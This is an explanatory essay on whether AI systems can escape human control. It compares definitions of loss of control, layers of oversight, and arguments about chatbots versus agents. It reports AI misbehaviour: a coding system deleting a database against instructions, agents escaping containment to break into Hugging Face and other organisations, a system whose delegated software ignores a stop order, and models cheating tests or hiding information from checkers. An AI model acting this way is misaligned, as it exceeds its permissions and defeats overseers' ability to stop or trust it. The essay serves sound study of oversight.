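# Can an AI system escape human control, and what can human oversight prevent?

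## What do "loss of control" and "human oversight" mean?

In AI safety, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Human oversight, the usual safeguard against it, means that people watch what a system does and have the authority and means to intervene. Both ideas now appear in law and government as well as in research papers. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to identify, respond to and report certain incidents, including loss of control (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, *The Loss of Control Playbook*, 2025). In Britain, the head of the security service MI5 raised the possibility of AI systems evading human control in his October 2025 threat update, and the House of Lords Library prepared a briefing on the subject for a debate in January 2026.

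A common argument is that people can lose control of an AI system only if someone puts it to work without oversight, and that a chatbot is easy to supervise because it acts only when prompted. How far this is true depends a good deal on the kind of system. A chatbot is a program that responds to a person's question or instruction and then waits for the next one. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using software tools, with limited human input between steps. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established, gives much the same definition in its *Preliminary Report*. An actuator is a device that turns a command into a physical effect, such as a motor, valve or brake.

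### Four definitions of loss of control

"Loss of control" has no agreed definition, and the main disagreement is over whether it includes failures that people can reverse. Some definitions cover only a loss that people have no evident way to reverse. Others also cover a failure that ends after ten minutes when someone shuts the system down.

Four documents show the range of definitions. The 30 countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence, and later writers usually quote the definition in its 2025 edition. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models accompanies the EU's AI Act and treats loss of control as a risk that companies must assess and reduce. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) quote both definitions in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, which applies an engineering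 method of accident analysis to AI. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) wrote *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* for the research organisation RAND. The latest of the four is the UN panel's brief of September 2026, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which followed a break-in by OpenAI's agents at another company, Hugging Face. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, gives the brief's definition.

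| Document | What has gone wrong | Does a temporary failure count? |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 edition | AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" | No: there must be "no clear path to regaining control" |
| EU Code of Practice | Humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Yes |
| Somani and colleagues (RAND) | Human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI | Apparently, if the consequences could be catastrophic |
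| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system | Yes, on the plain wording |

Stix and colleagues apply the first two definitions to a real case, in which a coding system wiped an entire production database (the live records a business runs on) although its instructions told it to change nothing. This is loss of control under the Code, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but not under the Safety Report, because regaining control was simple. The Code's definition may even cover a model that cheats to get a high score on a test. Its breadth depends almost entirely on the word "reliably", since a system that obeys on most days but ignores an instruction on one cannot be reliably directed, however quickly someone then switches it off.

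The RAND definition does not mention recovery. But much of the advice in the same report concerns containment, which would be pointless if every loss were final. Somani and colleagues warn, however, that containment may fail once a system has gained significant control over resources. The UN panel's wording is close to the Code's. In its press release, the panel says it does not predict "severe" loss of control, which implies that milder forms exist.

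Whether loss of control has already happened can depend on how the term is defined. The House of Lords Library, drawing largely on the Safety Report, wrote that experts agreed current systems could not undermine human control. Later in 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that "significant loss of control events" were already happening and gave the Hugging Face break-in as his example, the Hindustan Times reported. The two statements differ partly because of new evidence and partly because they use the term differently. People did stop the agents in the break-in, and a loss of control that people can stop does not meet the Safety Report's test.

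The wider sense is more useful for studying how well oversight works, because temporary failures leave a record of who noticed, how long it took, and which safeguard held. But it can also include trivial failures. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate defines loss of control to include any system that behaves contrary to the instructions of its designers or operators. Read literally, this definition covers a customer-service chatbot that ignores a word limit. Stix and colleagues worry about this sort of "crying wolf", so they sort losses of control by degree.

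### Three grades of loss

Their lowest grade is **deviation**, which means some harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily. For example, an office manager asks an AI assistant to archive old messages, but it deletes a week of new ones. She switches it off and restores the backup.

**Bounded loss of control** covers great damage or suffering that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. For example, an AI system that manages an electricity grid could black out several cities, and engineers could need days to regain control and restore power.

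**Strict loss of control** is as severe as an event can be, such as the extinction of humanity. It is also permanent, like the extinction of an animal species.

The grades differ in severity and persistence. Severity is how many people are affected and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which involves both preventing the system from taking further unintended actions and halting the damage it has already started. Both parts matter in the grid example because engineers may shut the AI system down in a minute, but cities could still be without power for a week.

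To set the boundaries between the grades, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage, which they used as a stand-in for both severity and persistence. The boundary between deviation and bounded loss comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more (about $1.4 billion after inflation). A summary from Apollo Research, which published the *Playbook*, calls the grades approximate, and there are good reasons to treat them that way. Because a single dollar figure represents both severity and persistence, the scheme cannot place an event that is severe but brief, or mild but very hard to stop. The 12 scenarios also range from $30 billion to $550 trillion in damage, so none of them falls in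 the lowest grade. The literature up to 2025 had concrete scenarios of catastrophe but hardly any of the small failures that people have actually had to deal with.

### Passive and active loss

The grades describe how bad a loss is. A separate distinction, also from the 2025 Safety Report, describes how it comes about.

In passive loss of control, people stop exercising effective oversight. The House of Lords Library gives several reasons why they might. A system's decisions can be too opaque, complex or fast to follow. Staff can trust automated output too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. Competition can push organisations to automate more than they can supervise. In these cases, the system may be working exactly as its designers intended and need not resist anyone.

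In active loss of control, the system behaves in ways that undermine control, for instance by hiding information from the people who check it. Someone may have designed it to be hard to control, or it may be misaligned, meaning that its behaviour conflicts with what people intended. Misalignment can arise when developers specify a goal badly. Active loss of control does not require malice or consciousness, and an overseer does not have to prove intent before treating it as a failure.

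The two kinds of loss can make each other worse. A firm that no longer reads its logs has suffered a passive loss, and it is also less likely to notice if a system starts leaving things out of them. Passive loss can also happen gradually, as people hand over one decision after another for years. Stix and colleagues excluded this gradual disempowerment from their study because its outcome was too uncertain for their method, so their grades are a poor guide to it.

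### Oversight and control

People, including regulators, often use "oversight" and "control" to mean the same thing. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates them by timing and purpose. Control operates before or during an action and aims to prevent failure. It includes both fixed technical limits and human decisions in real time. Oversight works after the event or at the level of policy and management, and aims to detect failures, correct them, or give people a reason to avoid future ones. For example, a speed limiter on a delivery van is a form of control, while a manager who reads the van's trip records afterwards is exercising oversight.

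The distinction between oversight and control matters because overseers who see a failure coming can prevent it only if they have some control over the system.

Oversight and control can be hard to tell apart in practice, as Manheim and Homewood concede. In their example, human inspectors work at the end of a factory line. A manager can describe them as outside overseers who reject faulty goods, or as one part of a larger system that controls its own output, but their work is the same either way. It matters more whether they can recognise a faulty item and whether anything happens when they reject it.

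"Human oversight" ordinarily means that a person has the authority and means to intervene. This is closest to what Manheim and Homewood call active oversight, in which a person monitors a system in real time and can step in. That person may be "in the loop", approving each action before it happens, or "on the loop", watching the system act by itself and able to interrupt it.

Neither arrangement guarantees much on its own. Manheim and Homewood describe systems designed so that a person only approves what the computer has already decided, with no room for judgment. They call this a "veneer of human oversight" over an automated process. An auditor therefore learns very little when an organisation reports that it has a human in the loop. The auditor also needs to know which risk that person is supposed to catch, and how.

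### The layers that an action passes through

Most organisations rely on several safeguards, called oversight layers, between an AI system's output and its effect. Suppose a small firm has an AI assistant that reads incoming invoices and drafts payments, and a clerk must release each payment before any money moves. The assistant's actions reach the layers in this order.

1. **Limits on permissions.** A permission is an authorisation for a system to take a given kind of action. The assistant may read invoices and write drafts, and it has no authorisation to send money. Stix and colleagues recommend the minimum that the task needs, which security engineers know as the principle of least privilege. This layer works even when nobody is watching, but only against actions that somebody thought of in advance.
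2. **Approval before the action.** The clerk checks the draft and releases or rejects it. She is in the loop.
3. **Monitoring during the action.** A supervisor watches the day's payments as they go out, perhaps with software that raises an alarm at an unusual amount. He is on the loop.
4. **A stop function.** The supervisor can halt all further payments. The layer depends on the one before it, since he will not press the button for a problem he has not noticed.
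5. **Review and repair afterwards.** An accountant compares payments with invoices at the end of the month, and the firm asks the bank to reverse the wrong ones. Manheim and Homewood use bank fraud as their own example of a failure that people sometimes catch late and can still undo.

Manheim and Homewood would call the permissions, the clerk's decision and the stop function forms of control, and the accountant's review oversight in the narrow sense. Even after the money is gone, the review can keep the firm from repeating the mistake and can warn others. But Manheim and Homewood judge that after-the-fact methods are not enough to prevent loss of control, especially where an accident can cost lives.

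### Information, time and means

A layer that depends on a person works only if the overseer has enough information to recognise the problem, enough time to respond before the harm is done, and the means to stop or limit the system. Manheim and Homewood similarly write that active oversight is possible only if the supervisor understands the system and its outputs and can intervene before problems appear. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) ask a related question about whether society as a whole can recognise dangerous processes and act while intervention can still work.

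In the clerk's case, each condition can fail separately. For example, the assistant might draft a payment to the right supplier for the right amount, but with the wrong bank account number.

If her screen shows only the supplier's name and the amount, she can't see the error. She will still release the payment, even with all morning to check it and a button to reject it.

If she can see the account number beside the supplier's usual one, but has 300 drafts to clear in a five-hour shift, she has one minute for each, including those that need a phone call. She might catch the error, but she might equally be rushing to finish, in which case the firm's formal approval step involves little actual checking.

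Or she has the number and the time, and spots the mistake, but she can't stop the draft from going out. The software releases every draft at five o'clock unless a manager cancels it, and the manager is on a plane.

Meeting one condition well does not make up for failing to meet another. A better screen doesn't help someone who has no reject button. The time available for oversight, though, depends partly on whether the action can be undone. If the bank will reverse a payment for two days, the firm has two more days to notice a problem, and the clerk's minute matters less. If nobody can undo the action, all three conditions have to hold before it takes effect.

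Some systems fail a condition by their nature. Manheim and Homewood mention fuel injection in a car engine, which works too fast for any person to supervise, so engineers build in limits beforehand. They also mention AI-written changes to complex software, whose effects a reviewer may not understand even with plenty of time.

The means to stop a system can be the hardest condition to verify, because a stop command may appear to have worked when it has not. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator withdraws its authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but another piece of software, to which the system had delegated part of the job, keeps issuing changes until it is too late to cancel them safely. The operator noticed the problem in time and gave the right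 order, but could have found out that the order had failed only by checking the actual shipments.

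## Can control be lost only if a system is deployed without oversight?

The argument that people lose control of an AI system only by leaving out oversight starts from a plain fact about software. Somebody has to connect a program to a bank account, a mail server or a motor before it can do anything with them. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. An AI system can affect the world only through the access that people give it.
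2. People can attach oversight to any access they give.
3. Oversight catches dangerous behaviour, or stops it, before it does serious harm.
4. Therefore, people lose control of a system only where they left oversight out.

The conclusion needs only the first and third premises. The second adds that people could have prevented any loss of control that occurs. Even if all three are true, it doesn't follow that people will attach the oversight, and much of the disagreement is about whether they will.

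### Pinker on handing over power untested

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a short version of the argument in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), in response to thought experiments in which a powerful AI causes disaster by following a badly worded goal literally. In one, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. In *We're told to fear robots* (2018), an extract from the book in Popular Science, Pinker calls these stories self-refuting. They require people who are brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI yet foolish enough to "give it control of the universe without testing how it works". They also require a machine that can rewire human brains but can't understand a simple request.

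Pinker also defends the first premise. He writes that without human cooperation, an AI that tried to seize power would remain an "impotent brain in a vat". He borrows an example from the computer scientist Ramez Naam, in which a superintelligent program designs a faster chip for itself but then has to wait for a factory to make it, which requires energy, imported materials and airlocks. Pinker also advises against building a computer that is malevolent, always on and tamper-proof.

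He returned to the point in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), where he accused Stuart Russell and others of imagining a technology without obvious safeguards and then announcing that it must have them. Pinker thinks nobody would build such a technology without safeguards, because the need for them is obvious. In another essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he adds that people who predict runaway technology underestimate how strongly norms and institutions keep technology serving human purposes.

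This argument works well against the thought experiments, which tend to leave out the engineers. But it relies on a prediction about how organisations behave, and Pinker's evidence for it is fairly thin. He says that engineers develop AI step by step and test it before use, as they do other technology, and that in 2018 people were still not ready to let self-driving cars loose on city streets. He also observes that no program had made a move towards taking over the lab. The programs he had in mind captioned photographs and played Go, so their good record is little evidence of how agents that can run code and use the internet will behave.

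### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a much fuller case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which had large effects but took decades to spread and stayed under human control. They present this as the median outcome they expect but don't give it a probability.

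Their argument depends on a distinction between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to change its environment. An AI model might know more about running a power station than any engineer, but it has no power over the station until someone connects it to the controls. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they say a loss of control requires two further steps, from capability to power and from power to loss of control. They want to block the first step, whereas people who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can prevent it, so they work on the second by trying to align the system's goals with human interests.

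They don't propose to block it by having a person approve everything. If every action needs approval, they argue, most of the benefit of automation disappears. The approver then turns into a "rubber stamp", or a competitor with a less safe product takes the business. (Attention also tends to drop when most of the requests are harmless, which is known as approval fatigue.) They stress that approval of every action is only one form of human oversight, and an extreme one. Narayanan and Kapoor rely instead on safeguards that mostly come from older kinds of engineering:

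- audits before a system goes into use and at intervals afterwards;
- monitoring that calls in a person when behaviour departs from what is expected;
- fail-safes and circuit breakers, which put a system into a safe state or halt it when it crosses a set limit;
- least privilege, and designs that let people reverse what the system has done;
- simpler and more reliable AI systems that check more capable ones.

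Several of these work without anyone's continuous attention. A cap on payments holds at three in the morning, when the supervisor is asleep.

Companies will want such safeguards, on this view, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". Regulation can fill the gaps. Organisations will also want to see a system do minor work reliably before they trust it with important decisions. If a robot told to buy paper clips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paper clips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception, in which a system might behave well in tests and badly later, as an engineering problem. Defenders can examine the system's internals and use AI to look for signs of deception.

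They leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. They also acknowledge that a company could be so large that its failure would hurt everyone, for example if its agent controlled almost every consumer device and caused data loss on an enormous scale. An agent run by an obscure firm, they add, might escape and copy itself. They look to defences elsewhere to counter that risk, such as better cybersecurity and tougher infrastructure.

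Some critics of the essay reject its comparison with electricity, because slow adoption reflects how institutions work and is weak evidence about what a technology can do once they have adopted it. Others point out that "business sense" concerns ordinary performance. A product that fails once in a million tasks can be very profitable, even though that one failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

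Testing in stages can also give false reassurance, as one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted it. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to explain why complex AI spreads slowly where mistakes are costly. But the developers did test the tool, the result reassured them, and hospitals used it.

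### What people hand over

The first premise is most persuasive when applied to the setting in which a system works. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a severe loss of control would require a system that has the capability to undermine human control, tends to use that capability harmfully, and works in an environment that gives it the opportunity. Researchers understand the capability and the tendency rather poorly, but the environment is largely a matter of human choice. The report describes three features of that environment.

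**Criticality** is the importance of whatever the system interacts with. Energy grids, financial systems and cloud computing platforms are highly critical. **Access** means the resources and channels through which the system can affect the world, such as an internet connection, other software or conversations with users. **Permissions** include running code, opening accounts and moving money.

Suppose a hospital uses the same AI model for three jobs. In the first, it answers questions about visiting hours on the website, and a wrong answer might mean a wasted bus journey. In the second, it sorts referral letters by urgency. It can only open one folder and reorder the letters in it, but a mistake could leave a cancer patient waiting for weeks. In the third, it orders drugs, with access to suppliers and permission to spend money. The stakes in the third job are obvious, so a manager would probably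 ask for some checks. The danger in the second is easier to miss because the system has so little access. Even a small permission can be dangerous when the task is critical, so people can't judge how closely to watch a system just from a list of what it may do.

People may also give a system more access than they realise. Access to cloud computing, for instance, may let a system create new computing resources, which a customer-service chatbot cannot do. Stix and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider every action that a resource could make possible, including harmful ones, and to restrict the resource through permissions. They also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interest. Even if they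 are right, a user may believe that clicking "allow" is in her own interest because the work will get done sooner.

The first premise is true in the sense that any chain of events an AI system sets off begins with something people supplied, if only a computer and electricity. But it is false if it means that a system can reach only what people intended it to reach. According to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026), two OpenAI models got out of a contained environment and reached the internet in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Contained environments are meant to prevent such access.

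The second premise is mostly right, but oversight requires someone to build the monitor, pay the reviewer and accept the delay. Stix and colleagues suggest that organisations weigh the benefits of wider permissions against the risks of reducing human oversight. They also recommend checking for failures that could spread between connected systems. If a retailer's ordering agent responds to a supplier's pricing agent, each firm can supervise its own system without anyone watching how the two affect each other.

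### Two meanings of "oversight"

The third premise changes a great deal depending on what "oversight" means.

"Oversight" could mean effective oversight, in which the overseer has the information, time and means to deal with the problem. The claim that control can be lost only without oversight is then nearly true by definition, although a well-placed overseer can still make a bad decision. Whenever people lose control, an investigator can find some missing condition and say that effective oversight was absent, so no incident could count against the claim. Investigators may still find it useful as a reminder of what to look for, but a manager cannot use it to predict whether the supervision she has arranged will work.

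"Oversight" could also mean only that a supervisor exists. The clerk who releases invoice payments without seeing the account numbers is a supervisor in this sense. On this reading, the claim is a real prediction, and the third premise needs evidence.

The two meanings of oversight are easy to confuse. Someone might defend the third premise by picturing an alert expert with a stop button, then apply the conclusion to any system that has a person assigned to it. Pinker's remark about testing allows the same confusion, since a developer can test a system and still miss the fault. Narayanan and Kapoor are more careful, rejecting the thin sense of oversight outright and naming the safeguards they would use instead.

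They still have to show that those safeguards work on AI. They write that techniques from cybersecurity and other fields have succeeded with traditional software and apply equally to AI, but the second claim is a forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious. It finds that existing methods can lower failure rates, but that none can yet deliver the reliability that critical fields require. When the report came out in February, researchers were still developing ways to automatically collect information about what agents do, especially where several agents interact. These findings don't show that the safeguards fail, but they do show that the third premise is an empirical claim, which may hold for some safeguards and kinds of system and not for others.

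### Oversight that fades

Passive loss of control can begin without anyone deciding to give up control. The procedure still requires a signature, but people check less well before they sign.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two studies that suggest how this could happen. In one, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after they began to use AI assistance. In the other, a randomised experiment, 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The clinical result is a modest drop in a single study, and an annotation task is very different from supervising an autonomous agent. Still, in both cases human checks became weaker without anyone removing them. A sufficiently capable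 AI system might also weaken the oversight around it.

A defender of the argument can answer that oversight needs maintenance. Narayanan and Kapoor already call for periodic audits, which could cover the supervisors as well as the software. A hospital might ask its clinicians to read some scans without AI every month, so that it would notice if their skill declined. Some research also suggests that people rely less on mental shortcuts when a task makes them think slowly and deliberately.

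This is a good answer, but it makes the argument more demanding. An organisation must maintain oversight after adding it, so "left oversight out" has to become "left oversight out or let it lapse". It also has to spend money testing a safeguard that appears to be working, which is probably the easiest kind of spending to postpone.

### Harm before deployment

Deployment comes after testing and means using a system for real tasks, whether for the public or inside the company that built it. The argument, as people usually state it, therefore implies that a system still being tested is not yet dangerous. Pinker treats testing as what makes a system safe to use. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI's benefits and risks as arising mainly from deployment rather than development.

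Events in July 2026 suggest that control can also be lost during testing. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, days after OpenAI revealed the break-in at Hugging Face. The affected organisations did not have to deploy anything themselves to be harmed.

Replacing "deployed" with "connected to anything that matters" would improve the argument. If an AI system can reach the outside world during a test, people should supervise it according to that access, whatever its developer calls the exercise. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this change without much trouble, since the defences they favour include stronger security at the places an attacker might target, which helps wherever an attack begins.

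This is a bigger problem for Pinker's argument, because testing cannot be the safe step before all exposure if a test can itself do harm. To show how an agent behaves with real tools, a test has to supply those tools or very convincing imitations. The more realistic the test is, the more it may need the oversight that people associate with deployment.

Internal use counts as deployment, but it raises a similar problem. Stix and colleagues list AI research and development among the high-stakes settings, alongside critical infrastructure and the military. A model that helps a company write its own research code may have wide access to important systems before any customer has used it. Customers and regulators may not know how closely staff monitor it.

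### Competition that rewards fewer checks

The second premise is that people *can* attach oversight, but a company may have good reasons not to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that organisations may face pressure to cut back on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop, including limits on access and permissions. Organisations may also expect a lasting advantage from adopting AI early.

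Stix and colleagues expect this pressure to grow because, as systems improve, companies and governments will have more reason to use them in complex, high-stakes work and give them wider permissions. They think that unless people manage this carefully, society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough capability, access and permissions that a trigger could lead to loss of control. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so aligning the systems' goals would not remove the danger. The argument is theoretical, and Stix and colleagues do not estimate how likely any particular scenario is.

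Jacob Coxon, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, told the New York City Council in October 2026 that AI companies have a startup mindset: "move fast, break things, fix them later". He said this was fine for a photo-sharing app but not for technology as powerful as AI. The Korea Times reported that he also thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on its current path. Coxon is a useful witness to the culture of the two companies, but his forecast is a personal judgment, and other experts disagree with it.

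Narayanan and Kapoor reply that races to cut safety are an old problem and that regulation is a known remedy. They cite American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and early aviation, where companies could save money on safety while workers or customers bore the harm. Regulation stopped the race by making the companies pay for that harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped to cause these results, which is plausible, but they draw on only four companies and leave open how the fourth, Tesla, will fare.

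Social media is their counterexample. Companies competed to build more compelling recommendation systems and arguably neglected safety, and regulators were slow to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference partly to how easily harm can be traced to a product. After a car crash, investigators can usually work out whether the car failed, and the company's reputation suffers immediately, but researchers still disagree about which social harms recommendation systems caused. Some uses of AI will resemble cars in this respect and others social media, so weak oversight will hurt a company's business much more reliably in some uses than in others.

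The two halves of their case are also hard to reconcile. They reject approval of every action partly because a less safe competitor would win. If they expect competition to remove the strictest form of human oversight, they need a reason why it wouldn't remove weaker forms too. Their reason is that errors cost money. This is a strong reason when errors are frequent, show up quickly and harm the company that made them. It is weaker when failures are rare or harm outsiders instead. Because rival states have no regulator above them, it may be weakest for military AI, which they exclude.

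Some people who run AI companies also seem to doubt that competition will reward caution. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the whole industry should slow down to put safeguards in place, and warned that without them a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year, according to The Korea Times. If careful companies reliably won, he would have less reason to ask his rivals to slow down too.

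### Losing control when no AI gains it

All the objections so far concern control *of an AI system*. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) argues that this is too narrow. It defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, as long as the result was not going to happen anyway. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway. Someone who hopes to win the lottery isn't in control either, because he can't reliably win.

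On their account, a person or group needs four things to be in control. They must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. They need enough capacity to handle whatever obstacles arise, which engineers call requisite variety. And the parts of the organisation, including any AI it uses, must work toward roughly the same goals. AI can damage any of these without taking control itself.

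One of their examples is a court that receives a flood of fake evidence generated with AI. The court no longer has enough staff to sort the real material from the false and still decide cases correctly within a reasonable time. Even if everyone who submitted the evidence had supervised their AI system closely, and every system had done exactly what it was asked, the court would still have lost control of its work. In this wider sense of losing control, the conclusion of the original argument is false.

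A defender could fairly say that this changes the subject. The argument was about whether an AI system can escape the people responsible for it, but the fake evidence came from people who misused systems that obeyed them. The definition is also so broad that it could presumably include a postal strike. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has long been possible.

But the court example exposes a gap in the third premise. A supervisor watches one system for signs of misbehavior, and in this case there are none. A law firm can have complete control of its drafting assistant while the local court loses control of its caseload. Chin and colleagues recommend asking who is in control, and at what level.

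## Is a chatbot that only answers prompts easy to supervise?

Chatbots best support the view that people lose control of AI only by leaving out oversight. A chatbot computes nothing until somebody types a question, and it stops once it has answered. The answer is text, which can't move money or open a valve, so a person has to read it and act on it before it changes anything outside the conversation. Most people also use chatbots through a company's website or app, and the company can replace or withdraw the model for all of them at once.

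Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, took this view in Evans's *With the rise of LLMs, what should we really be concerned about?* (2023), an interview for the publisher Elsevier. He said that nobody has to worry about ChatGPT "crawling out of the computer and taking over". He described a language model as a statistical algorithm that has no mind and doesn't contemplate the question.

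But Wooldridge also expected chatbots to cause deaths in a more ordinary way. He described a teenager with medical symptoms who is too embarrassed to see a doctor, asks a chatbot instead and gets bad advice. The two views are compatible, because a chatbot that stays where its makers put it can still harm people who act on its advice.

### The "tool AI" proposal

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky made a more general case for systems that only give answers. Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was reviewing a research charity that wanted to make sure a future superintelligent AI would have safe goals. He thought the charity had overlooked the simpler option of building a tool instead of an agent.

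His example was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he could, but it only scores the possible routes and displays the best one. If he dislikes the route, he can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as a difference in the second of two instructions:

1. Calculate which action would best achieve a given aim, using a fixed set of data.
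2. In a tool, show that action to the user, with its likely results and the alternatives. In an agent, carry it out.

Where programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the code that acts. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a program to deceive its user, since it has no aim that deception could advance. He concluded that a very intelligent tool could be extremely useful and "far more safe" than an agent.

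One objection was that a tool needs data, and collecting data is a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that the program could work with the data it had and recommend what else to collect. He added that people could later stop reviewing some steps, once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. This answer is sensible, but it also describes how a tool can gradually become an agent.

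Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, responded in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He focused on the step that Karnofsky had treated as simply displaying an answer, and argued that some answers are impossible for people to check. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but the full basis for that move was a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a program recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people couldn't confirm for themselves that the protein would fold as the program predicted.

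Designers might therefore score the program on how well people understand its predictions, but then the program selects its words for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrows an example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells him that he will certainly die soon, so he ends his life, and the disease is gone at no cost. The prediction was accurate because the answer made it come true. Scoring the program on good outcomes creates a different problem, since a falsehood might produce a better outcome than the truth. Yudkowsky wrote that telling an AI to "just make suggestions" is "just more English", which somebody still has to turn into a safe program.

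Karnofsky and Yudkowsky both imagined a program that searches through possible actions and scores them. Today's chatbots instead use language models, which generate text and which developers train to produce responses that score well on various measures. Text is the model's whole output, so training directly shapes the step that Karnofsky thought harmless. If one of the measures is whether users like an answer, the model can learn to please them with less accurate answers, which is a modest version of Yudkowsky's worry. Still, Karnofsky was right that a general-purpose system could be very useful while leaving the action to its user.

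### Why tools turn into agents

Even if an AI tool is safe, people may not keep it as just a tool. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will replace tools with agents because agents are more useful.

Speed gives firms a reason to remove human checks. Suppose a person's checks take up a fraction *h* of the time that a process needs. Even if every other step becomes instantaneous, the process can run at most 1/*h* times as fast as it does now, a limit that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. A trader who accounts for half the delay in each decision limits her firm to twice its present speed, however good its software becomes. As the software improves, she accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay, so the firm gains more by removing her. Customers also have a reason to prefer systems that act without waiting for a person. A driver wants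 to be at her destination, and directions are only a means of getting there.

The other reason is that the ability to act can improve the answers themselves. An agent can choose which data to examine, look something up, or spend longer on the hard part of a problem. Gwern adds that an agent can always decline to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool. This argument is about performance and doesn't show that the agent would be as safe.

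Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the change, but the prediction has held up well. Companies now connect the models behind their chatbots to software tools, and a chatbot that can send the email it has drafted is an agent. The argument that a chatbot is easy to supervise therefore applies only as long as its provider limits it to answering prompts.

### People as a text system's hands

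Gwern also doubts that people will keep checking a tool they have come to trust. Drivers follow Google Maps so readily that its advice can change the traffic over a whole area. The program has this large physical effect even though it doesn't control any cars.

*AI risk as a global environmental problem* (Häggström, 2023), a set of lecture slides, uses the same point to answer people who say that AI must affect the physical world to be dangerous. Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, argues that an AI without robots can use humans, and that the key capability for this is social manipulation. His examples include Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe that the company's LaMDA model was sentient and said so publicly, and Kevin Roose, a journalist who published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for him.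 These cases show that a chatbot can affect someone strongly, but not that it can get someone to do a particular thing.

The Bing case also shows a gap in testing. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the developers evidently didn't expect conversations to last more than a handful of turns, and that the chatbot went wrong in the long ones.

A chatbot can affect the world through people who act on its answers, even if it doesn't manipulate them. For example, a bookkeeper might ask a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula, paste it in without reading it, and send the wrong tax figures to forty clients. Formally, she would be a human in the loop, since nothing could happen until she acted. But even if she read the formula, she could catch only the mistakes she recognised, and she would be asking for it because she didn't know how to write it.

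### What an overseer of a chatbot can see and do

People have strong means to intervene. The bookkeeper can close the window, and the provider can change the model's instructions, restrict an account or bring back an older version. But withdrawing a model doesn't undo what people have already done with its answers, and someone who has downloaded a model can keep running it after the developer withdraws it. Wooldridge worried about this second problem, in which anyone can obtain a model without safeguards and nobody can control its use.

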